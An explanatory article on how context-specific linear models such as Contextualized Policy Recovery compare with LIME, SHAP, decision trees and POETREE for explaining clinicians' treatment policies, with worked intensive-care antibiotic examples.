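# Local and global explanations of sequential decision policies: when context-specific linear models are enough

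## What local and global explanations of a policy are

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything the decision-maker has observed and done so far. A doctor's prescribing habits are a policy, and so is the program that steers a robot. Few policies are written down, and a neural network's policy is stored in many numbers that nobody can interpret by reading them. An explanation of a policy is a simpler description that a person can understand. A global explanation is a single description meant to cover every case, while a local explanation covers one case or one history and may change when the history changes.

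A recurring example in this literature is a doctor in intensive care deciding each day whether to give a patient antibiotics. In *Contextualized Policy Recovery*, Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues (2023) used the records of 4,195 patients from MIMIC-III, an intensive-care database, with up to six steps per patient. They predicted the decision from seven measurements: temperature, white blood cell count, heart rate, blood pressure, potassium, hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) and creatinine (a marker of kidney function).

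On the fourth day, the patient's history consists of three days of measurements and three decisions. Let h be the history, x today's measurements and a the action. In *POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022), the policy is π(a | x, h), the probability of a given x and h. The history matters because the setting is partially observable, meaning that the doctor sees only signs of an infection and never the infection itself. In one of the paper's simulations, the doctor treats anyone who has tested positive at any of the last three steps. Two patients who both test negative today can therefore get opposite decisions, which no rule based only on today's test can reproduce.

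The behaviour policy is the policy behind the treatment decisions in hospital records. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the pattern of treatment decisions aggregated over physicians and patients. It need not match any one doctor's decisions.

Fitting a model that reproduces observed decisions is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the analyst treats each recorded decision as a label and trains a model to predict it. The analyst has to use existing records because it would be unethical to withhold antibiotics from patients just to see how a doctor responds. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2023) distinguish copying behaviour from understanding it. A recurrent neural network, which summarises the past in a list of hidden numbers,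 may copy decisions well without making the reasons for them clear. They also object to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal a decision-maker seems to pursue, because a goal for the whole task gives little information about any single action.

### Coefficients and scores

The standard readable model of a yes-or-no decision is logistic regression. It works with odds, the probability of treating divided by the probability of not treating, so that a probability of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number: zero when treatment is as likely as not, positive when it is more likely, negative when it is less. Logistic regression makes the log-odds a weighted sum of the measurements:

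log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₇x₇

Each weight, or coefficient, is the change in the log-odds when its measurement rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A coefficient of 0.7 on temperature means each extra degree roughly doubles the odds of treatment. Log-odds of +2 correspond to a probability of 0.88, and log-odds of −2 to 0.12.

Studies usually grade such models with two scores. One is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen treated case than to a randomly chosen untreated one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability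 by 100 would make the predictions absurd but leave AUROC unchanged.

The Brier score depends on the predicted probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of treatment and the doctor's decision, counted as 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the doctor treats and 0.64 if the doctor does not. If doctors treat half of all cases, a model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25. If they treat a tenth, a model that always predicts 0.1 scores 0.09, even though it is just as uninformative. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different treatment rates.

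A correct model does not necessarily have a high AUROC. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) reports simulations of disease risk in which 100,000 people had events at exactly the rates given by a risk score. The score's AUROC was only 0.67 when the risks clustered in the middle of the range, and 0.93 when most of them lay near 0 or 1. The same arithmetic applies to treatment decisions. If doctors treat borderline patients about half the time, even their true policy would have an AUROC well below 1 as a model of their decisions. A middling AUROC may therefore reflect inconsistent decisions rather than a poor model, so it helps to compare it with the AUROC of a flexible black-box model on the same records.

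### What "local" can mean

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a definition that covers both kinds of explanation. Let f be the function to explain, T a readable model from some class of candidates, and A a region of possible inputs. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T reproduces f on that region. Ω(T) measures complexity, for example the number of rules or of non-zero coefficients. T is an explanation of f on A if

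L(T, f, A) ≤ (lowest error of any candidate on A) + ε  and  Ω(T) ≤ κ

where the analyst chooses the tolerances ε and κ. The explanation is global if A contains every input relevant to the task, and local if A is a ball of some radius around one input. Fidelity is the usual word for how closely T reproduces f.

A policy's inputs include histories, and it is not obvious how far a patient on day two is from a patient on day five. Partly for that reason, "local" has come to mean three different things.

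One is a surrogate, a simple model fitted around a single input of an opaque model. The best-known method is LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* For the patient at hand, LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the black-box model on each. It gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original and fits a short linear model to the results. Formally, it picks the model g from a readable class G that minimises

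L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )² and πₓ(z) = exp( −D(x, z)² / σ² )

Here f(z) is the black-box prediction for z, an altered copy of the original input x, and z′ is a simplified, human-readable form of that copy. D measures the distance between z and x. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and changing it can change the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues state that fidelity near one input does not imply fidelity elsewhere. A feature that matters a lot overall may not matter for this patient, and vice versa.

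LIME's coefficients also differ from logistic coefficients. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, the surrogate is linear in the predicted probability, and fitting it to log-odds would change what its coefficients mean. In a logistic model with a coefficient of 2, the probability rises at a rate of 2p(1 − p) per unit of x, which is 0.50 for a patient at p = 0.5 and 0.18 for one at p = 0.9. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME would give these two patients quite different slopes, although the logistic model uses the same coefficient for both.

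"Local" can also refer to an attribution, which divides a single prediction among the features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which computes each feature's share as the average change in the expected prediction when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the values could become known. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. In a linear model with independent features, a share equals the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, rather than the coefficient alone, so a patient with an average temperature gets a share of zero for temperature no matter how strongly temperature affects the decision.

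The remaining sense belongs to models that are themselves linear once the history is fixed:

log-odds of treating = b₀(h) + b₁(h)x₁ + … + b₇(h)x₇

Contextualized Policy Recovery is a model of this kind, in which a neural network maps the history h to the coefficients. For a given history, the model uses exactly these coefficients for all values of today's measurements x. They are not a local approximation of an opaque model, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a ball or a σ. The step from h to the coefficients is opaque. A reader can see how much today's temperature counts for this patient, but not why it counts more than it does for another patient.

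*TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) summarises a common way of sorting methods in explainable reinforcement learning. This scheme separates models that are readable by construction from explanations added after training, and explanations of a whole policy from explanations of one decision. LIME and SHAP are applied after training and explain one decision. A context-specific linear model is readable by construction, but only for one history at a time.

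Whether a local explanation is enough depends on what the model is used for. Matsson and colleagues argue that someone who wants to explain how doctors treat patients should ideally be able to follow the model's entire calculation. A hospital that uses the model at the bedside may only need to understand its prediction for the current patient, in order to catch errors.

### The model and the people behind the data

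An explanation of a fitted model may not explain the people whose decisions went into it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which is part of the message header. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The explanation was correct and useful for understanding the classifier, but it would make no sense as an account of how people write about atheism.

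Researchers often treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% made this mistake, compared with 16.1% in leading journals. They then simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the true relationships. The explanations were right on average but badly wrong for some datasets. A correct account of the data required an accurate model, but accuracy did not guarantee one. For one dataset, ten models had nearly the same accuracy, yet the same feature ranked first of twenty in one model and eleventh in another.

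Correlated features, which are common in medical records, did the most damage. Deuschel and colleagues dropped hemoglobin from the antibiotics data because its correlation with hematocrit exceeded 0.95. If both had stayed in, a model could have put the weight on either one with almost no change in its predictions, and the fit would not have shown which one the doctors looked at. Models that are readable by construction have the same problem. The coefficients of a context-specific linear model can misrepresent how the doctors decided, even though they describe the model itself exactly. The doctors may also have acted on something that the seven measurements leave out, in which case the model will attribute its effect to whichever measurement is correlated with it.

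Wang and colleagues offer a partial check on a feature ranking by comparing it across equally accurate models. Across datasets, rankings were correct more often when the models agreed, with a correlation between agreement and correctness of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Hospital records don't contain the true policy, so they don't allow a direct check, which is why Pace and colleagues simulated patients.

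Describing how doctors decide also differs from describing the disease. Hüyük and colleagues model the doctor's beliefs about the patient's condition and allow those beliefs to be biased, because they want to describe the doctor's decisions, whether good or bad.

### A coefficient that describes nobody

Suppose x is temperature, scaled so that +1 is a high reading and −1 a low one. When a patient had no antibiotics yesterday, a high reading leads doctors to start them, and the log-odds of treatment are +2x. When a patient is already on antibiotics, a high reading leads doctors to stop a drug that seems not to be working, and the log-odds of treatment are −2x. Suppose also that there are 100 patient-days of each kind.

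| Antibiotics yesterday | Temperature x | Log-odds of treating | Treated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +1 | +2 | 88 |
| No | −1 | −2 | 12 |
| Yes | +1 | −2 | 12 |
| Yes | −1 | +2 | 88 |

Doctors treated 100 of the 200 patients at x = +1 and 100 of the 200 at x = −1. A single logistic regression on temperature, fitted to all 400 days, therefore has a coefficient of zero and predicts 0.5 for everyone. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.25. Two regressions, one for each history, recover the coefficients +2 and −2, with an AUROC of 0.88 and a Brier score of about 0.11.

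Temperature drives every decision in the table, yet the pooled fit implies that doctors ignore it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a review that shares three authors with Contextualized Policy Recovery, calls this kind of average a phantom population because it matches no actual subgroup. Running SHAP or LIME on the pooled model would not help, because both would give temperature no weight, which describes the model correctly but not the doctors. If the only candidates are straight lines in x, the pooled line still meets the formal definition of a global explanation, because the definition requires an error close to the lowest available, which here is no better than a coin toss.

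The earlier global rule failed because it left out the history, and a global rule that includes the history works. Let s be +1 for patients without antibiotics yesterday and −1 for the others. The single rule "log-odds = 2sx" then covers all 400 days exactly, and it is no harder to read than two separate regressions.

The set of local models and the one global rule are two ways of writing the same thing when there are only two histories, but they are no longer interchangeable for a reader when there are many. In the antibiotics data, 4,195 patients over as many as six steps could yield about 25,000 sets of coefficients. Each is readable alone, but someone who has read a handful still cannot say what the hospital does in general. Deuschel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that describing decisions one context at a time is "often sufficient" for understanding what people do in practice.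 When is a set of local models a good description of how people or machines decide, and when would one rule be better?

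## How context-specific linear models are built

Context-specific linear models come from statistics, where the coefficients at first varied smoothly with one variable, such as the calendar year. Later models let the coefficients depend on satellite images, text and eventually a patient's whole treatment history. The more the coefficients could depend on, the harder it became for readers to see how they change.

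### Coefficients that follow a curve

A varying-coefficient model predicts an outcome y from measurements x₁ to xₚ and one further variable u, which sets the weight of each measurement:

expected y = a₁(u)x₁ + a₂(u)x₂ + … + aₚ(u)xₚ

In *Statistical methods with varying coefficient models*, Fan and Zhang (2008) credit the varying coefficient model to Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu in 1991 and an extension of it to Hastie and Tibshirani in 1993. One of their examples is infant mortality in China. An ordinary logistic regression gives each risk factor the same effect in every year, which is implausible for a country that has changed so much since 1949. If the coefficients vary with the year, each factor gets a curve instead, and a plot of the curve shows how the factor's influence rose or fell.

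To estimate the curves at one value of u, say 1970, the analyst fits a regression in which observations close to 1970 count most. For a numerical outcome, this means choosing the a's and b's that minimise

Σᵢ ( yᵢ − Σⱼ [aⱼ + bⱼ(uᵢ − u)] xᵢⱼ )² · K( (uᵢ − u) / h )

K is a weight that shrinks with distance from u, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the window. The b's let the coefficients change linearly within the window, and the a's are the estimated coefficients for 1970. Repeating the fit for other years gives the coefficient curves. LIME also uses a weighted local fit, but it fits another model's predictions, whereas this regression fits the recorded outcomes.

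Choosing the bandwidth h means trading bias against variance. In Fan and Zhang's formulas, the bias is proportional to h² and the variance to 1/h, so doubling h quadruples the bias and halves the variance.

This method works well when u is a single number, but it fails for medical histories. On day four, an antibiotics patient's history contains 21 measurements and three decisions. If these were all independent and evenly spread, a window that matched the three decisions and covered half the range of each measurement would include one patient in 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and the dataset has only 4,195 patients.

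One way around the problem is to give up the free curves. Tibshirani and Friedman (2017), in *A Pliable Lasso*, let each coefficient depend on variables such as gender, age or time through a linear formula:

bⱼ(z) = βⱼ + γⱼ₁z₁ + γⱼ₂z₂ + …

The lasso penalizes the absolute size of coefficients, which sets many to exactly zero, so most of the γ's drop out of the model. Multiplying bⱼ(z) by xⱼ gives ordinary terms such as γⱼ₁z₁xⱼ. The whole model is therefore one equation that fits on a page, like the rule "log-odds = 2sx" for the two kinds of antibiotics patients.

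### Coefficients from a neural network

A neural network can use a much richer context, because it learns which parts of it matter and doesn't need near-identical cases. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) split each case into a context c, which can be an image or a text, and attributes x that a person can interpret. An encoder network turns c into coefficients, and a linear model applies those coefficients to x.

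In one task, Al-Shedivat and colleagues predict which households are poor from survey attributes, using a satellite image of the area as the context. The encoder can give the same survey answer one weight in a city and another in the countryside. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes the context variables as effect modifiers, the statistical term for u in a varying-coefficient model. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that in Hastie and Tibshirani's original work, each coefficient depended on its own single modifier. In the poverty task, every coefficient can depend on the whole image.

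An unrestricted encoder may overfit and produce unstable coefficients, and it leaves the reader with thousands of separate coefficient sets. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore also offer a restricted version, in which the encoder can only mix the entries of a fixed dictionary:

θ(c) = α₁(c)θ₁ + α₂(c)θ₂ + … + α_K(c)θ_K, with every α ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1

Each dictionary entry θₖ is a set of coefficients, many of them zero. If a dictionary has two entries, with temperature coefficients of +2 and −2, a patient with mixing weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gets a temperature coefficient of 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. A reader can study the K entries as a short list of the patterns in the data, even though the network that mixes them is opaque.

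Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, drop the split between context and attributes. Their coefficients depend on the same inputs that they multiply:

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + θ₂(x)x₂ + … + θₙ(x)xₙ

Without further constraints, a linear model whose coefficients θ(x) come from a deep network is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For example, with one input and θ(x) = x, the model is f(x) = θ(x)x = x². At x = 3 the coefficient is 3, but the slope of f is 6. By the product rule, the slope is θ(x) + xθ′(x), and the coefficient leaves out the second term.

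A training penalty on the gap between the slope of the model f and the coefficients pushes the network towards coefficients that vary slowly, so that near any given input the model behaves almost like a linear one. A setting λ determines how much accuracy to give up for this stability. The inputs can also be a few learned concepts instead of raw features. In a model of handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens.

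### Contextualized Policy Recovery

Contextualized Policy Recovery (CPR) keeps the split between context and attributes and applies it to decisions over time. The context is the history, and the attributes are the current measurements. Deuschel and colleagues base this on an assumption about decision-makers: recent information matters most, and older information changes the effect of what is new. With a = 1 for treatment and a = 0 for no treatment, the model is

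θₜ = g(x₁, a₁, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

log-odds of treating at step t = bₜ + θₜ · xₜ

where θₜ · xₜ is the sum of each coefficient times its measurement, and the intercept bₜ is a further output of g.

The encoder g is a recurrent neural network. Deuschel and colleagues tried a plain one and an LSTM, a variant designed to retain information for longer. After each step, the encoder combines its list of hidden numbers with that day's measurements and decision to get a new list, which a small network then converts into coefficients. The encoder uses the same weights at every step, so it can handle a history of any length.

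On the first day there is no history and the hidden numbers all start at zero, so every patient gets the same coefficients, as in an ordinary logistic regression. From the second day on, the coefficients can differ between patients.

The antibiotics data contain daily averages of measurements, and an average for the day of the decision could include readings taken after the patient received the drug. Deuschel and colleagues therefore use the previous day's averages as xₜ.

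#### Why the encoder does not see the current measurements

The encoder receives only data up to step t − 1, so θₜ does not depend on the current measurements, and the slope of the log-odds with respect to each measurement is exactly its coefficient. CPR has this property by construction, while Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola need a penalty to approximate it.

The restriction also means that, for a fixed history, the model cannot represent a doctor who treats at both very low and very high temperatures, or one who worries about a high heart rate only when blood pressure is low.

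If the encoder received xₜ, it could compute the whole decision and put it into the intercept, leaving the other coefficients uninformative. The coefficients could also be ambiguous. If the log-odds contain the product of temperature and heart rate, for example, the same policy can be described with heart rate setting the coefficient of temperature or with temperature setting the coefficient of heart rate. Fan and Zhang report this problem for varying-coefficient models in which u is itself a combination of the x's. If the expected outcome contains a product of two such combinations, the data can't determine the coefficients.

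In CPR, the analyst chooses in advance to treat the history as the context. CPR therefore always represents a product of yesterday's and today's temperatures as yesterday's reading changing the weight of today's, although the reverse description would fit the records equally well. The finding that temperature counts for less after treatment thus depends partly on Deuschel and colleagues' assumption about how doctors use old and new information.

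#### Training

Each patient-day contains one decision, which is far too little to determine seven coefficients and an intercept. Yao and colleagues call the general problem ill-posed: separate parameters for every observation cannot be estimated unless the observations share some structure. In CPR they share the encoder. Training never sets a patient's coefficients directly. It adjusts the weights of g, which produces the coefficients for everyone, so as to minimise the average over patients and days of

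−aₜ log pₜ − (1 − aₜ) log(1 − pₜ) + λ Σⱼ |θₜⱼ|

where pₜ is the predicted probability of treatment. The first two terms are the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gave a low probability to what the doctor did. A prediction of 0.5 costs 0.69 either way. The last term is a lasso penalty on the coefficients that come out of the encoder.

Deuschel and colleagues trained on 70% of the patients, chose the settings on another 15% and tested on the remaining 15%. For antibiotics they chose 32 hidden units and λ = 0.0001, the smallest value they tried. With λ that small, coefficients whose absolute values sum to 5 add only 0.0005 to the training loss, so the penalty probably removes very few of them. The antibiotics models are easy to read mainly because they use only seven measurements.

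#### Fixed traits

Age and gender don't change from day to day like the rest of the history, so CPR uses a network to convert them into the initial hidden state, which would otherwise be zero. *Contextual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) had proposed the same method for other sequence tasks, using a context network trained together with the rest of the model.

Deuschel and colleagues applied this approach to the records of 1,605 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study, where the decision at each visit is whether to order an MRI brain scan. When the initial state includes age, a 60-year-old and an 80-year-old can have different coefficients at the first visit. This difference can persist at later visits because each hidden state depends on the previous one. The analyst doesn't have to sort patients into age groups.

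### One patient over two days

The following numbers are invented and much smaller than a real model. There are two measurements, temperature T and creatinine C, both in standard deviations from the average, and the encoder has a single hidden number s. It starts at s = 0 and updates after each day by

new s = tanh( 0.5 × old s + 0.2 × T ± 0.7 )

with +0.7 if the doctor treated and −0.7 if not. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The coefficients are

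intercept = −0.5 + 2s, temperature = 1 − 0.5s, creatinine = −0.3 − 0.6s

On day one the patient has T = 1.5 and C = 0. With s = 0, the log-odds are −0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 1.0, which is a probability of 0.73. The doctor prescribes antibiotics. The encoder then computes s = tanh(0.3 + 0.7) = 0.76, which gives new coefficients for day two.

On day two the temperature has fallen to T = 0.5, but creatinine has risen to C = 1.5, a possible sign of kidney trouble. The last row of the table shows what the model would predict from the same measurements if the doctor had not treated on day one.

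| Case | s | Intercept | Temperature coefficient | Creatinine coefficient | Log-odds | Probability of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Day two, treated on day one | 0.76 | 1.02 | 0.62 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Day two, not treated on day one | −0.38 | −1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 | −0.77 | 0.32 |

For the treated patient, each standard deviation of creatinine roughly halves the odds of another dose. With average creatinine, the probability would have been 0.79. For the untreated patient, creatinine hardly matters and temperature matters about twice as much. The coefficients make this easy to see, but they don't show why s is 0.76. A reader can trace that value to the treatment and the fever in this toy encoder, but a real encoder has 32 hidden numbers in place of s.

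If the doctor stops the antibiotics on day two, the cross-entropy for that day is −log(0.45) = 0.80. Its slope with respect to each coefficient is (p − a) times the corresponding measurement, which gives 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.82 for creatinine and 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.27 for temperature. Training moves against the slope, so it pushes the creatinine coefficient for this history further down. It can do this only by changing the encoder's weights, which also changes the coefficients of other patients, especially those with similar histories. The coefficients for a patient with an unusual history therefore depend largely on other patients' records.

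### CPR global

In the ordinary version of CPR, the intercept comes straight out of the neural network. If it is high, nobody can read off which past events raised it. Deuschel and colleagues developed a second version, CPR global, that builds this part of the log-odds up from explicit terms for each past day:

log-odds of treating = θₜ · xₜ + μₜ

μₜ = α( βₜ₋₁ · [xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁] ) + (1 − α)μₜ₋₁

The square brackets stand for the list of a day's measurements together with the decision. A second encoder produces a second set of coefficients, β, and βₜ₋₁ depends only on events before day t − 1. The analyst chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.

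To see how a past day enters, write cₜ for βₜ · [xₜ, aₜ] and substitute the formula for μ into itself:

μₜ = αcₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)μₜ₋₁

= αcₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)cₜ₋₂ + (1 − α)²μₜ₋₂

= αcₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)cₜ₋₂ + α(1 − α)²cₜ₋₃ + (1 − α)³μₜ₋₃

Every substitution brings in one more factor of 1 − α. If μ starts at zero on day one, the sum ends there:

μₜ = Σₖ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ βₜ₋ₖ · [xₜ₋ₖ, aₜ₋ₖ], for k from 1 to t − 1

A term from k steps back is thus multiplied by α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹. With α = 0.5, the factors are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The model computes each day's β only once, so after that the day's contribution to μ can only shrink, at the same rate for every measurement and patient.

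For the invented patient, let α = 0.5 and let the day-one β's be 0.4 for temperature, −0.2 for creatinine and 1.4 for treatment. Then μ on day two is 0.5 × (0.4 × 1.5 + 1.4) = 1.0, of which 0.3 comes from the day-one fever and 0.7 from the day-one antibiotics. With θ₂ as before, the log-odds are 0.31 − 1.14 + 1.0 = 0.17, which gives a probability of 0.54. On day three the two contributions halve to 0.15 and 0.35.

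Deuschel and colleagues describe this version as fully globally interpretable. It is global in the sense that it covers the patient's entire record, with an exact linear term for every past measurement and decision. But neural networks still produce both θ and β, and their values differ from patient to patient, so each formula remains a local explanation by the usual definition.

The "exact linear effect" of a measurement is also exact only while the coefficients stay fixed. Suppose the patient's temperature on day one had been one standard deviation higher. Its term in μ would rise by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. But the first encoder also takes that temperature as input, so the hidden number would go from 0.76 to 0.83, θ₂ would change, and the day-two measurements would contribute about 0.08 less. The log-odds would therefore rise by 0.12, not 0.20. The terms add up exactly to the prediction, but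 the term for a past measurement does not give the full effect of changing that measurement. The coefficients on the current measurements do give the full effect, because neither encoder has received those measurements yet.

### More than two actions, and other recent variants

CPR's published loss allows any set of actions, but Deuschel and colleagues fitted only yes-or-no decisions. When Matsson and colleagues compared models on four clinical tasks, they could use CPR only for the MRI decision. The choice of drug for rheumatoid arthritis had eight options, and the decisions in sepsis and chronic lung disease had 25 each.

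Al-Shedivat and colleagues had already given the formula for several outcomes. Each action i gets its own row of coefficients wᵢ and its own intercept bᵢ, all set by the context:

P(action i) = exp(bᵢ + wᵢ · x) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ + wⱼ · x)

The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of actions i and j is (bᵢ − bⱼ) + (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x. Only differences between rows matter, because adding the same numbers to every row doesn't change the probabilities. A coefficient is therefore meaningful only relative to a reference action.

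The formula is easy to implement but produces a lot to read. The sepsis data have 18 measurements, so with one of the 25 actions as the reference, each history would come with 24 × 19 = 456 numbers, compared with eight in the antibiotics model. A linear model that needs 456 numbers for a single patient-day is hardly a simple description.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) uses decision trees instead of linear models for treatment decisions in arthritis and sepsis. One of its models has a separate tree to predict whether the doctor will switch treatment, and another adds a tree for the first decision, when there is no earlier treatment to switch from.

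One reason to generate coefficients from context comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) compares two ways of giving a network a context z and an observation x. The usual way is to join them into one input. If the network is built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive inputs unchanged, its output is made of flat pieces. The product zx is curved, so the network can approximate it with many pieces but cannot match it exactly over a whole region. The second way is to use z to generate the weight on x. The network can then produce zx exactly by setting the weight to z.

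A large enough black-box network can approximate the product closely, so the theorem doesn't imply that CPR must predict better than a black-box model. The theorem also doesn't make the weights readable, since in the reinforcement learning system x can be a set of features that other layers have computed. In CPR, x is temperature and creatinine.

Yao and colleagues prove that a model that sets its coefficients from context is equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, applied to context and measurements jointly. This holds when the context features are fixed in advance, prediction is linear and the loss is squared error. Under these conditions, the many local models are equivalent to one global model. The theorem does not cover CPR, which learns its context features during training and uses cross-entropy loss. CPR's coefficients still multiply the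 measurements, but its learned features have no clinical names, so the global equation cannot be written in clinical terms.

Other researchers have removed the neural encoder altogether. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025) starts from a trained agent and divides its possible situations into regions around a set of reference points, with each situation belonging to the nearest point. Every region has its own linear policy, fitted to imitate the agent. In one task the inputs are two coordinates, x and y, and the action consists of two continuous numbers, Δx and Δy. Around the point (0.545, 0.817) the formula for the first is

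Δx = −0.124x − 0.035y − 0.964

and around (0.154, 0.051) it is

Δx = −5.328x + 5.256y + 0.191

As in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's networks, the coefficients depend on the same inputs that they multiply. However, they are constant within a region, so they equal the true slopes of the fitted policy everywhere except at the borders, where the policy can jump. These policies use only the current situation, which would not be enough to model a doctor who goes by earlier test results. In return, all the regions and their formulas fit into one table that a reader can go through line by line.

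## How models of a whole policy are built

A model of a whole policy has to cover every patient on every day, so it needs a fixed way to summarize each patient's history. The analyst can define the summary by hand, and then an ordinary decision tree or regression is enough. Alternatively, the model can learn a summary during training, which may keep more of what mattered to the doctor but is harder to interpret.

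### Summaries written by hand

Matsson and colleagues use a patient with rheumatoid arthritis to illustrate the usual summaries. Disease activity is a score, with 10 as the cutoff between low activity and moderate or high activity. The drug rows show what the doctor chose at the previous visit.

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Visit 5 | Maximum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease activity | 4.7 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
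| Cancer | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Methotrexate | – | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TNF inhibitor | – | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| JAK inhibitor | – | no | no | no | no | no |

A window keeps the most recent visits in full. With a window of three, the model gets visits 3 to 5 and loses the 10.5 at visit 2, the only score above the threshold. Patients on their first or second visit don't have three visits yet, so the analyst has to choose how to fill the gaps.

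An aggregate condenses the whole record into one number per variable, such as a maximum, a mean or a running total. This patient's highest score is 10.5, and the running total for methotrexate is three visits. For a yes-or-no variable such as whether a drug was given, the maximum shows whether the patient has ever had the drug. Aggregates keep early events but lose their order. A patient whose score had just jumped to 10.5 would have the same maximum, but a doctor might well treat that patient differently.

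A logistic regression on such summaries uses one equation for all patients, and every term has a clinical name. However, each past event can only raise or lower the log-odds by a fixed amount. A history of cancer can make a drug less likely to be chosen, but it can't change the effect of today's disease activity unless the analyst adds a product of the two, as in the rule "log-odds = 2sx".

A decision tree can find such combinations without help. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single variables, and the answers lead to a leaf, which gives the share of training patients in that leaf who received each treatment. If a question about disease activity appears only on the branch for patients who are not taking a drug, the disease activity score doesn't affect the tree's output for anyone else.

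A reader can follow any path through a decision tree by hand, but the tree may be large. To predict which drug arthritis patients switched to, Matsson and colleagues needed about 30 leaves for a near-optimal tree. A balanced tree of that size uses about five of its 29 questions for each patient. The researchers consider such a tree hard to grasp as a whole but still useful for checking a single decision. In practice, then, people would read a large tree one path at a time, much as they would read a local explanation.

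### POETREE

POETREE, short for Policy Extraction through decision Trees, learns its summary of the history inside the tree. Pace and colleagues use a soft decision tree, in which each fork gives a probability for both branches instead of a firm yes or no:

p(right) = σ( w · z + v · h + b ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

Here z stands for today's measurements and h for a list of numbers that summarises the history. Each fork is a small logistic regression. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the way, so a patient who goes right with probability 0.8 at one fork and 0.7 at the next reaches the leaf after the second fork with probability 0.56. These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can train all the forks together.

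Every leaf has three outputs: a probability for each action, a new history vector and a prediction of the next measurements. The most probable leaf supplies the predicted action and the history vector, which goes back into the same tree at the next visit. Pace and colleagues interpret the predicted measurements as what the doctor expects to happen. But training mostly compares them with what did happen, so they may be more accurate than the doctor's expectations, or just different. Another training term encourages predictions that would lead to the same next action as the real measurements.

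Training begins with a small tree. The algorithm replaces a leaf with a fork and two new leaves, which start as slightly altered copies of the old one. It trains the new part and keeps it only if predictions improve on patients set aside for validation. Once no new fork improves predictions, it retrains the whole tree and removes branches that few patients reach. For the MRI decision in Alzheimer's disease, the final trees were about three forks deep.

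#### One variable per fork

A fork that combines every measurement with every number in the history vector is hard to read, so Pace and colleagues simplify it in two steps. At any given visit the history vector is fixed, so they add its contribution to the intercept, giving b′ = b + v · h. They then keep only the measurement with the largest weight. If that weight is positive, the rule becomes

go right if z_max > −b′ / w_max

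Suppose, as an invented example, that a fork has a weight of 1.5 on temperature and 0.3 on creatinine, and that b′ is −0.6. The simplified rule sends patients right if their temperature is more than 0.4 standard deviations above average. If another history raises b′ to 0.3, the threshold falls to −0.2. The history can change a fork's threshold but not its weights, whereas in CPR it can change both. In the fitted antibiotics tree, the temperature threshold changes depending on whether the patient's past suggests an infection.

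The tree shown is a simplified version of the trained tree, with each split reduced to one variable. This lowered the share of antibiotic decisions predicted correctly from 79.9% to 75.9%.

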